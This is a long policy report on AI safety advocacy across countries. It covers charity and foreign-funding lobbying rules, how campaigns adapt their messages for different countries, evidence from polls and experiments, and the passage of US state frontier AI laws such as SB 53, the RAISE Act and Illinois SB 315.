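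A joint march publicly associates each partner with whatever the other does next. Before agreeing to one, partners should write down which demands they will present on stage, which tactics they rule out and who will speak to journalists. Charities need to be even more careful. *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance*, from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, warns them not to let a non-charity partner link them to a political party or candidate.

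PauseAI UK marched under its own name on 21 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) put the turnout at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds". On either count, PauseAI could by then draw hundreds of marchers without Pull the Plug. Many of its recruits had joined in response to the news. Weekly volunteer sign-ups rose from about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in to 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about superintelligence.

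### How much lobbying a charity may do

Charitable status brings tax relief and often makes it easier to get foundation grants. In return, charities in the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada may not back a party or candidate, and most of these countries also limit lobbying to change the law.

**England and Wales.** A charity can't exist for a political purpose, which includes changing the law in Britain or abroad. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022) gives the example of a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, which the commission would refuse to register. It would accept an environmental charity that opposed airport policy as part of its work. By the same reasoning, the commission would probably refuse a group founded to get superintelligence banned, but a charity founded to research and explain AI risks could lobby for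 a ban. That charity could put all its resources into lobbying for a time, as long as this didn't become its "continuing and sole activity". A non-profit company without charitable status avoids these limits but gives up the tax relief charities get.

Until 2018, Canadian charities could generally spend only about 10% of their resources on non-partisan political work. They can now spend up to 100%, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Public policy dialogue and development activities by charities*, although their purposes must still be exclusively charitable.

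In the United States, the rules depend on the type of organisation. The tax code has about thirty types of exempt organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, but campaigners mostly choose between two. A 501(c)(3) charity offers donors a tax deduction but can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation can lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors normally get no deduction. Many campaigns set up one of each.

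A 501(c)(3) charity can choose to have its lobbying measured by spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that, up to $1 million in total. A charity that doesn't choose this test is held to a vaguer rule that lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of its work. If it loses its exemption for breaking that rule, it owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS.

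**Germany's** statutory list of charitable purposes doesn't include AI safety. In 2019 the Federal Fiscal Court ruled against the anti-globalisation network Attac, holding that influencing public policy is not a charitable purpose in itself. A charity may try to influence policy in pursuit of a listed purpose, such as science or consumer protection, but only as a secondary activity. A group that plans mainly to lobby will therefore probably not get charitable status. With or without that status, it must join the lobby register if it regularly contacts the Bundestag or the federal government.

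Suppose a charity with a budget of $1 million spends all of it for a year on asking legislators for an AI law. In Canada this is lawful if the law would advance the charity's purposes. In the United States, the charity's limit under the spending test is $175,000:

- 20% × $500,000 + 15% × $500,000 = $175,000
- Excess: $1,000,000 − $175,000 = $825,000
- Tax at 25% of the excess: $206,250

If it kept this up over a four-year period, it could also lose its tax exemption. A Canadian charity could therefore give an American partner excellent advice on persuasion that would have ruinous tax consequences if followed.

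### When the money comes from abroad

The origin of the money raises separate legal questions.

| | Charity that only lobbies | Lobbying paid for by a private foundation abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not allowed; a 501(c)(4) can do it | Allowed, but the lobbyists may have to register |
| England and Wales | Allowed for a time, not permanently | Allowed |
| Germany | Likely to lose charitable status | Allowed; the group must disclose large donors in the lobby register |
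| Canada | Allowed if it serves charitable purposes | Allowed |
| India | Not for a political purpose | Only with government registration or permission |

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who do political work in the US at the direction of any foreign organisation, including a private one. Lobbyists for a private foreign group can usually register under the ordinary lobbying law instead. Britain's foreign influence scheme, which started in 2025, covers political work directed by foreign states, so a grant from an American foundation doesn't trigger it. Several of these countries also ban foreign money from election spending altogether.

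India is much stricter. Under its Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, a non-profit must register with the home ministry, or get permission for a particular donation, before it can accept money from abroad. Registration normally requires a three-year record of work. Parties, candidates and organisations that the government classes as political can't accept foreign money at all. In 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed the last category to groups with a connection to party politics, so a group doesn't fall into it just by supporting a public cause through protest.

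In the same year, India's Parliament banned recipients from passing foreign money on to other groups. PauseAI Global gives its national groups small grants for activities. A German chapter could share such a grant with another group in its country, but an Indian chapter could not.

### The boomerang pattern

Local campaigners whose government ignores or represses them sometimes need to send evidence to allies abroad. The allies then persuade their own governments, or an international body, to put pressure on the first government. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). Argentine human rights groups did this under the military dictatorship of the 1970s. Their evidence about people the regime had abducted helped persuade the United States to cut military aid.

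The pattern works only if the outside government has leverage, meaning control over something the target wants. This is a serious problem for AI campaigners, because most frontier developers are American and few governments have much leverage over Washington. The EU has some because it can set conditions for selling AI in its market.

Pressure from abroad can also strengthen the practice it is meant to stop. Keck and Sikkink compared two early campaigns by Western missionaries. In China, local reformers took over the campaign against binding girls' feet and presented it as a way to strengthen the nation, and the practice declined quickly. In colonial Kenya, missionaries and officials led the campaign against female circumcision among the Kikuyu. Defending the custom became part of resisting colonial rule, and the campaign failed.

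In a more recent case, Indian officials stopped Greenpeace India campaigner Priya Pillai at Delhi airport in January 2015. Pillai was on the way to London to tell British MPs about a coal project backed by a company registered there. The officials later argued that the testimony would damage India's image. A court ruled that they had acted unlawfully, but the government cancelled Greenpeace India's licence to receive foreign money that September. The local group will suffer most of any retaliation, so foreign allies should let it decide whether to go public.

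### Working in Chile, Malaysia and Lesotho

Most AI safety groups concentrate on rich countries. One advocate, who spent six to eight months drafting AI recommendations for bodies in Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and elsewhere, thinks this is a mistake, for four reasons:

- National rules are a fallback if the strongest foreign ones disappear, as President Biden's executive order did.
- Few people take part. Some consultations received fewer than ten submissions, and one government document wrongly assumed that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty.
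- Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have experience of bringing other states together, and could mediate between richer and poorer ones.
- Local risks differ. The police or a welfare ministry may be more dangerous users of AI than any company, and armies may use autonomous weapons in poorer countries first.

The second reason is the strongest. When a consultation draws only ten submissions, a careful one will almost certainly be read, and a ministry with few specialists may adopt parts of it. By comparison, a 2025 White House request for comments on AI policy drew more than 8,700.

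It is much less clear that this would change what frontier developers do. None of the three countries has a frontier developer, and much of the advocate's case concerns government uses of AI, such as surveillance and predictive policing. Better rules on these uses could protect many people without slowing the development of superintelligence. PauseAI Australia's volunteers have similar doubts about their own, much richer country. One of them, a maths teacher who emails and meets politicians, accepts that the same work would matter more in the United States, but does it because hardly anyone else in Australia does.

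Malaysia packages and tests a sizeable share of the world's chips and has a fast-growing data-centre industry, so its government could help verify a limit on large training runs. Lesotho has neither industry, so its influence would come mostly from its votes in the African Union and the United Nations. A group concerned only with frontier AI has a reasonable case for working in Malaysia, but a weak one for working in Lesotho unless a treaty is being negotiated.

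### How much civil society groups shape the AI agenda

Faveri, Shank and colleagues argued in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) that campaign groups were well placed to influence AI rules around late 2022, but that their position has since weakened. Governments gave way one after another as large companies pushed back. California's governor vetoed a major AI bill in 2024 after intense industry lobbying, and in 2025 Colorado legislators failed to pass changes meant to clarify and perhaps extend the state's AI law. Campaign groups have had even less influence on technical rules. About 150 organisations adopted Google's protocol for communication between AI agents while experts were still raising privacy and security objections.

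Google's charitable arm paid for the research, which if anything makes its criticism of corporate influence more credible. But Faveri and colleagues relied on selected examples and stopped updating their work in October 2025. By then California had passed SB 53, which advocacy groups co-sponsored, and public concern about AI has grown considerably since then.

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, it gave the institute early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, although the company could have been planning to do this anyway. Even if the letter did cause the change, getting a company to keep an existing promise is easier than getting a government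 to make a new rule. When PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but said she needed more public support.

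## Changing the message for a different public

Campaigners who try to build public support in a new country usually start from a message that worked elsewhere and have to decide how much of it to keep. It helps to take the message apart first:

- The claim is what the campaign holds to be true.
- The frame is the reason this particular audience should care.
- The messenger is the person who delivers it.

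An open letter from October 2025 kept the demand, the frames and the messengers separate. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked public figures to sign the same 30-word call for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A preamble offered several frames, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction. The messengers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the institute included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters.

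A campaign should make the same claim in every country, including how likely it thinks the danger is and how many experts agree. The framing can change to suit local concerns, as long as it is true and the proposed policy would address those concerns. For example, a campaign shouldn't tell German manufacturers that banning superintelligence will make them more competitive unless it has reason to think so. The messengers can also change, provided they believe the claim and the campaign is open about who pays them. To check its messages, a campaign can compare all the versions and consider whether any audience would feel deceived on reading the others.

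### How foreign ideas become local ones

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, introduced the term norm localisation in a 2004 article about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Around 1990, Australia and Canada proposed an Asian version of Europe's security conference, where rival states discussed their armies and their human rights records. ASEAN's members had long agreed not to interfere in each other's affairs, and they disliked the proposal. Think-tanks in the region kept the idea that rivals become safer by talking regularly, dropped the scrutiny of human rights, and suggested that ASEAN host the talks. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. Four years later, Thailand's foreign minister proposed that members comment on each other's internal problems when these affected their neighbours, but most members refused.

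Acharya concluded that a foreign idea does best when respected local people rework it to fit something their society already values. Nobody had persuaded ASEAN to give up non-interference. The security talks succeeded because they could be adapted to that principle, and the Thai proposal failed because it couldn't be.

Peggy Levitt and Sally Engle Merry studied a similar process on a smaller scale. In 2009 they described how women's organisations in Peru, China, India and the United States adapted international ideas about women's rights to local settings, a process they called vernacularisation. In the Indian city of Baroda and nearby villages, for example, activists combined those ideas with informal women's courts that heard complaints of domestic violence. The people who did this work were mostly staff and volunteers who knew both the international language of women's rights and the local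 one.

Levitt and Merry also identified a drawback they called the resonance dilemma. People accept an idea more readily when it sounds familiar, but a familiar idea is less likely to change what they think. AI campaigners face this dilemma whenever they talk about sovereignty. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who works with ControlAI, complained to Ahmed that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", before turning to the existential risk. British politicians can easily accept the first point, but the natural response is to build powerful British models, which does nothing to stop superintelligence and could add another competitor.

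### ControlAI's British statement, sentence by sentence

ControlAI begins the four-sentence statement that British legislators sign by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. These people serve as the messengers, and the sentence is equally true in Germany. It also makes signing easier, because a legislator only has to agree that these people gave the warning.

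The second sentence credits specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, with boosting growth, innovation and public services. This framing reassures legislators that signing doesn't mean opposing AI in general, and it suited a Labour government that had won the 2024 election promising growth and better public services. Most countries want both, so campaigners could keep the sentence and change the examples.

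The central claim, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", doesn't depend on anything specific to Britain. It is an unqualified prediction, and probably the sentence a sceptical legislator should think hardest about.

The last sentence calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That request depends entirely on a promise Labour made in its 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the party to keep its word, which is much safer than rebelling, and an opposition MP can point out a broken promise. Campaigners in a country whose government has made no such promise would need a different last sentence.

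ControlAI's Canadian text differs from the British one in its claim as well as its ask. The Canadian text says the experts have warned that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The warning they signed in 2023 called for the world to make extinction risk from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which doesn't mean that the risks from AI and nuclear war are at the same level. The British wording is closer to what the experts signed, so the Canadian version should use it too.

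On its main page, ControlAI counts its British and Canadian signatories together as supporters of one superintelligence campaign, below a call to prohibit the technology. The Canadians signed for a prohibition, but the British statement only mentions binding regulation. Some of the British signatories have since supported Alex Sobel's bill, but the rest have not necessarily endorsed a ban. Separate totals for prohibition and binding regulation would avoid implying that they have.

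The same word can mean different things in different countries. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that Trump seemed unaware of the technical meaning. An American who has picked up his usage might take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI, so campaigners in the United States now need to define the word every time they use it.

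### What Canada and Germany would need instead

Campaigners in both countries have had a fairly good substitute for Labour's promise since 21 September 2026, when 22 political leaders, including Canada's Mark Carney and Germany's Friedrich Merz, endorsed a joint call for control of frontier AI models. The leaders want developers to test models before release and let independent evaluators in, and they want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call isn't binding, but legislators can now ask Carney or Merz what has happened since.

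| | Britain | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to quote | Labour's 2024 manifesto | Carney's endorsement of the joint call | Merz's endorsement of the joint call |
| Law to acknowledge | No general AI law | No general AI law | The EU AI Act |
| Likely frame | Growth, public services, security | National security | Security, basic rights, digital sovereignty |
| Local messenger | Former defence and AI ministers | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal | German scientists and engineers |
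| Who can deliver the ask | Ministers and Parliament | Prime minister and cabinet | Federal government, through the EU and UN |

The German frames come from a 2026 motion in the Bundestag, whose sponsors wanted an AI policy that would strengthen competitiveness, basic rights, digital sovereignty and good work together. A German statement also has to mention the AI Act, or the first question will be why Germany needs anything more. One possible version would be:

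> Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Specialised AI helps German industry, research and medicine, but superintelligent AI would compromise the security of Germany, Europe and the world. The EU's AI Act does not prohibit building it. Chancellor Merz has called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for work towards an international body that can verify their safety. Germany should press for both in the EU and the United Nations, and for an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence.

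The German version keeps the British claim but uses German examples to reassure people about other AI, and its ask names the places where Germany has a say. A Canadian version could keep ControlAI's existing ask and quote Carney's endorsement just before it.

PauseAI Germany had already made a similar proposal in its lobby register entry, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). The entry calls for a ban on developing superintelligence under international law, with almost the same two conditions for lifting it as the October 2025 letter. The volunteers added a proposal for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a demand that Germany push for the agreement in the EU and the UN.

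ControlAI's own German entry was much vaguer. *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026) gave the group's aim as minimising the risks of powerful AI and building safety standards and oversight, and did not mention a prohibition. ControlAI replaced that version in January after less than nine hours, so it may only have been a first attempt. Still, an official who had read it and then heard the group ask for a ban could reasonably wonder which one it wanted.

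Digital-rights groups are likely to object to any German text that starts with extinction. In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch writes that proponents of one scenario think it "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and that this thinking affects where research money goes. A campaign could partly answer this objection by supporting enforcement of existing rules that protect people from present-day harms.

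### Leicht's case against global missions

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks safety groups are asking middle powers for the wrong thing, so better wording won't solve the problem. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he argued that these groups treat countries such as Canada and Germany mainly as a means of changing what happens in the United States and China. The groups are thus asking governments to use their limited influence over Washington to benefit the whole world, while voters and ministers want them to look after national interests.

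Leicht doubts that the lever works in any case. The EU can write rules for American developers, but if a rule becomes too burdensome, they can turn to the US government, which can threaten to retaliate. Rules with effects abroad, such as the EU's data protection law, worked best while few politicians were paying attention, and AI now gets too much attention for that. Leicht considers one paper by ControlAI and the research firm Conjecture admirably honest about what forcing the United States to change course would take. In Leicht's account, a group of middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage the digital infrastructure of a former ally, and each of them would have good reason to drop out.

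Leicht also argues that American safety advocates often have to answer the charge that they want to import European rules, and that calling a proposal "European-style" damages it. Groups that announce they are using foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies make this problem worse, Leicht writes, and give Washington a reason to reject even mild international agreements.

Leicht wants these groups to help their own countries instead prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, protect workers' incomes and write serious national AI strategies. Safety groups that hesitate to support European computing power because it might add a competitor to the race lose influence on all three issues. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht also warned that officials will soon notice if a group renames AI safety "AI security" but keeps the same demands.

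### The case for plain warnings

ControlAI (2026), in its report on the previous year's work, argues that preventing extinction is in Canada's national interest, not just a favour to the rest of the world, because if superintelligence killed everyone, Canadians would die too. Miotti makes the same argument to Americans, warning that uncontrollable AI systems could overpower governments and undermine "the sovereignty of every nation, America included". In Ottawa, Connor Leahy told a parliamentary committee that superintelligence could overpower even Canada's national security apparatus, according to openparliament.ca.

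The logic is sound if the legislator accepts the claim. It doesn't fully answer Leicht, though, because a country may be unable to do much about a real threat. A Canadian minister may agree that superintelligence would be fatal and still conclude that quarrelling with Washington would hurt Canada a lot and change nothing. ControlAI answers that a large enough coalition could use inspections and sanctions, as states have done against nuclear proliferation, and that governments will accept the sacrifices involved only once they understand the danger. It therefore insists on telling legislators about extinction "without mincing words".

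ControlAI has the better evidence on whether plain warnings put politicians off, since about half of the British legislators it briefed went on to sign the British statement. But they gave up very little by signing, and they were asking Britain to keep a promise of its own. Their signatures are therefore a weak test of Leicht's claim, which is about what governments will sacrifice.

The joint call of September 2026 came eight months after Leicht's essay and partly supports each side. Leaders of middle powers did take up a global cause, and more than 30 had endorsed it by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). However, neither the United States nor China signed, and the text contains no ban or slowdown. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the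 decision by first describing how AI could benefit Singapore, then arguing that cross-border risks need international safeguards. This is close to the localisation Acharya described, because Wong gave a national reason for a global request.

Britain stayed out of the joint call but pursued both approaches. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes how Andy Burnham promised in his UN speech that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement, while his AI minister announced stronger cyber defences and considered a law on reporting serious incidents. The minister's measures are much like what Leicht recommends. A group with three employees may have to choose between the two approaches.

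### What would settle the disagreement

The most direct evidence would come from a government facing penalties for its position. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose article PYMNTS summarised, want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits. If several countries did this and kept the rule after the United States threatened tariffs, Leicht's central point would be wrong. If they gave way at the first threat, ControlAI would have to explain why a ban on superintelligence would fare better.

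Campaigners could test the message much sooner. ControlAI plans to start work in France, where it could randomly divide the National Assembly's 577 deputies into two halves. Its email would open with the risk of extinction for one half and with protecting France from AI-driven attacks for the other, and ControlAI would count how many in each half agree to a meeting. If the response rate were about one in nine, as in Britain, the test would reliably detect only a difference of eight percentage points or more. Agreeing to a meeting also shows interest rather than commitment, so ControlAI should record who later signs and speaks.

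Testing for the harm that Leicht sees in the United States would require a separate experiment. Researchers could show American voters and congressional staff the same safety bill, tell half of them that European governments support it, and compare support between the two groups. Leicht's evidence so far is what advocates report hearing in Washington. Those reports should be taken seriously, but they can't show whether foreign campaigns caused the damage or whether any regulation of American companies would meet the same hostility.

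### What polls and experiments have found

Cross-country surveys mostly cover AI in general. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, with more than 28,000 respondents outside the United States. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. A campaign that relies on existing concern would therefore start from a much weaker position in South Korea than in Italy.

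Pew also found that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Being associated with Europe is probably an advantage in many countries, even if Leicht is right about Washington.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. That doesn't mean they would support banning part of the technology.

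Polls on AI bans are national, and their wording differs too much for a close comparison. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of about 2,300 British adults supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about the proposal by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The eight-point gap between the countries means little because the American question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, came twenty months later, and followed the Hugging Face break-in.

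Randomised experiments are better for choosing between messages, because they compare similar people who saw different texts. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published one of the few such studies to cover more than one country. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias. Participants still worried more about the immediate harms.

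This is useful evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It doesn't address AlgorithmWatch's point about research funding, because the experiments tested people reading headlines, not funders awarding grants. The experiments also didn't compare a national-interest frame with a global one, and both countries are English-speaking, so a German campaign would still have to run its own test.

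### Why support in a poll may not move votes

Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal has thought about the question for a few seconds and given up nothing, and may still vote entirely on rent or immigration. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that safety rules polled well, but AI safety was absent when people ranked the issues they cared about. Politicians look at the ranking because it shows which issues could lose them an election.

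A determined minority can also outweigh a contented majority. Suppose a candidate backs a ban that 68% of voters support and 25% oppose. If 1% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents switch their vote because of it, the candidate gains 0.68 points and loses 1:

- Gain: 68% × 1% = 0.68%
- Loss: 25% × 4% = 1%

Data centres, a more local AI issue, did move some American voters in 2026. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by tapping into anger about them. Residents who object to a noisy building nearby may have no view on superintelligence, so his victory was not necessarily a vote on AI risk, though it could easily be mistaken for one because he also called for a pause on AI development.

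Before the midterms, Leicht predicted in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that politicians would wait for post-election polling to learn how much AI had mattered, and would then feel they had to act before the next election. Campaigners can look for the same evidence. An open question about the most important issue shows better how much AI matters to voters than a question about a particular bill, because respondents have to bring up AI themselves. Pollsters can also show voters pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and other issues vary at random, and measure how much the AI position changes voters' choices. A campaign that shows a minister a favourable poll should also bring at least one of these results.

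## Copying AI safety bills from one legislature to another

A legislator can introduce another state's bill after changing little more than the name of the enforcing agency, whereas campaigners have to adapt a message for every public. American states have come close to copying bills this way on frontier AI, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws with nearly the same definitions and many of the same duties. The differences between successive drafts also show fairly well what legislators and governors would accept.

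### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The first bill in the series, California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost at least $100 million to train, along with some retrained versions of them. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely, and operators of computing clusters and third-party auditors would also have had duties. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

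Newsom then commissioned a report on frontier AI, which favoured transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *The new frontier*. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, replaced most of New York's definitions with California's,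 removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must disclose who owns them. The law also applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit could help the law survive a lawsuit under the constitutional doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with interstate trade. Any state that copies California's text could add the same limit in one sentence.

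Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and start having them audited.

| Step | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SB 1047 to SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, 10²⁶ threshold | Shutdown capability; duties on computing providers and auditors | $500 million revenue test; loss of control as a listed risk |
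| From the RAISE Act that legislators passed to the amended law | Safety framework, incident reports | Ban on releasing dangerous models; fines above $3 million | California's definitions and revenue test; reports before each release; ownership disclosure |
| From those two laws to SB 315 | Definitions, thresholds, safety framework, reports before release, New York's fines | Nothing major | Annual third-party audit; anonymous reporting channel for employees |

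Summaries of these laws sometimes disagree. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days. Anyone copying a provision should work from the signed text.

Two more states had bills pending in June 2026, when CSIS finished its review. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely. Michigan H.B. 4668, which was not close to final approval, would require an audit and could cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train, if the developer has spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks its sponsors were aiming at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. New York's legislators dropped a similar provision for cheap models.

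### How the audit survived in Illinois

California's legislators added a third-party audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

New York's original RAISE Act had an audit requirement that was missing from the law Hochul signed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence after the legislature passed the bill. But the Future of Privacy Forum's list of changes between passage and signature doesn't mention an audit, so legislators may have dropped the requirement before they voted. A campaigner trying again in New York would want to know which account is right, because the first suggests the obstacle was the governor's office and the second suggests it was the legislature.

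In the Illinois audit, an independent auditor checks once a year whether a large developer has followed its own published framework. This is narrower than supporters sometimes suggest, because the auditor doesn't test what a model can do or judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily, and some existing frameworks are full of phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which commit the developer to nothing.

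The industry was unusually split at the hearings. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill, while trade associations including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI wanted a national standard that covers only the most capable models and the worst harms. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also worked on SB 53, told senators that three leading developers had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

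Jeremy Kudon, who speaks for a coalition of AI startups, called the audit an expensive burden on companies with few or no lawyers. But the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so hardly any startup would have to pay for an audit soon. Kudon answered that $500 million won't be much revenue for an AI company for long, and that small firms building on open models might also fall under the bill's definitions.

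TechNet, another trade group, had a better objection. Its representative said that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements about safety without established standards or certification. The NYU Stern Center replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that auditors can check a company against its own promises without an agreed standard of safety. This answers most of the objection about standards, but it doesn't show that there will be enough competent auditors by 2028, and a weak audit could reassure people more than it should.

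Illinois legislators responded to some of the criticism by amending the bill. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Within a week, amendments specified who could conduct the audit, what it had to cover and how to protect trade secrets. They also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for changes. Schweikert doesn't say who asked for which changes, so Anthropic may have strengthened the audit, weakened it or both.

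Several things were thus different in Illinois:

- Two of the companies that would have to pay for audits supported the bill.
- The audit was mild, and it started late.
- California and New York had already made developers publish safety frameworks, so the audit was the only large new cost.
- Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and had released it only to selected organisations. Even the White House briefly considered reviewing models before release.

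One success isn't enough to show how much each of these factors contributed. The companies' support seems most likely to have mattered, because industry opposition helped to remove the audit requirement in New York. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have backed the bill because it was mild, or because they expected it to pass anyway. A group hoping to repeat the result could ask Edly-Allen's staff how many votes they had counted before the companies endorsed the bill.

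### Why the moderate bills passed

CSIS made the broadest comparison of these texts, covering nine frameworks: the six state bills above, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a model framework that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. They differ much more in which companies, models and kinds of harm they cover.

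CSIS concludes that moderate bills, which mostly wrote existing company practice into law, have passed, while the strictest have failed. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability. New York's proposed ban on releasing dangerous models didn't become law.

The strictest proposals did fail, but the sample is small. Of the six state bills, three became law, two were still pending and one was vetoed, so the pattern rests on a single bill and some deleted provisions. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, also came a year before the others, in a different political climate and before Newsom had the report. The comparison leaves out any moderate AI safety bills that died in committee, so it can't show how much moderation improved a bill's chances. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws, with about 91% of voting senators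 in favour.

Company support is one possible explanation. Developers can easily accept duties they already perform, and Anthropic published its framework partly to influence these debates. The trade associations opposed the Illinois bill and lost, but Illinois still fits this explanation if the attitude that matters is that of the few companies the law would bind.

Fear of conflicting state laws explains New York's rewrite better. Hochul's amendments brought New York's rules close to California's on almost everything, including points where New York's wording would have worked. In Illinois, lobbyists also urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard, and Kudon objected that the audit broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year. Legislators added the audit anyway, and they seem to have been willing to accept one important difference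 as long as the rest matched.

Federal pressure may also have played a part. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws were too onerous. This gave Hochul another reason to prefer a modest law that month. Illinois went further half a year later, so the pressure can't have been decisive there.

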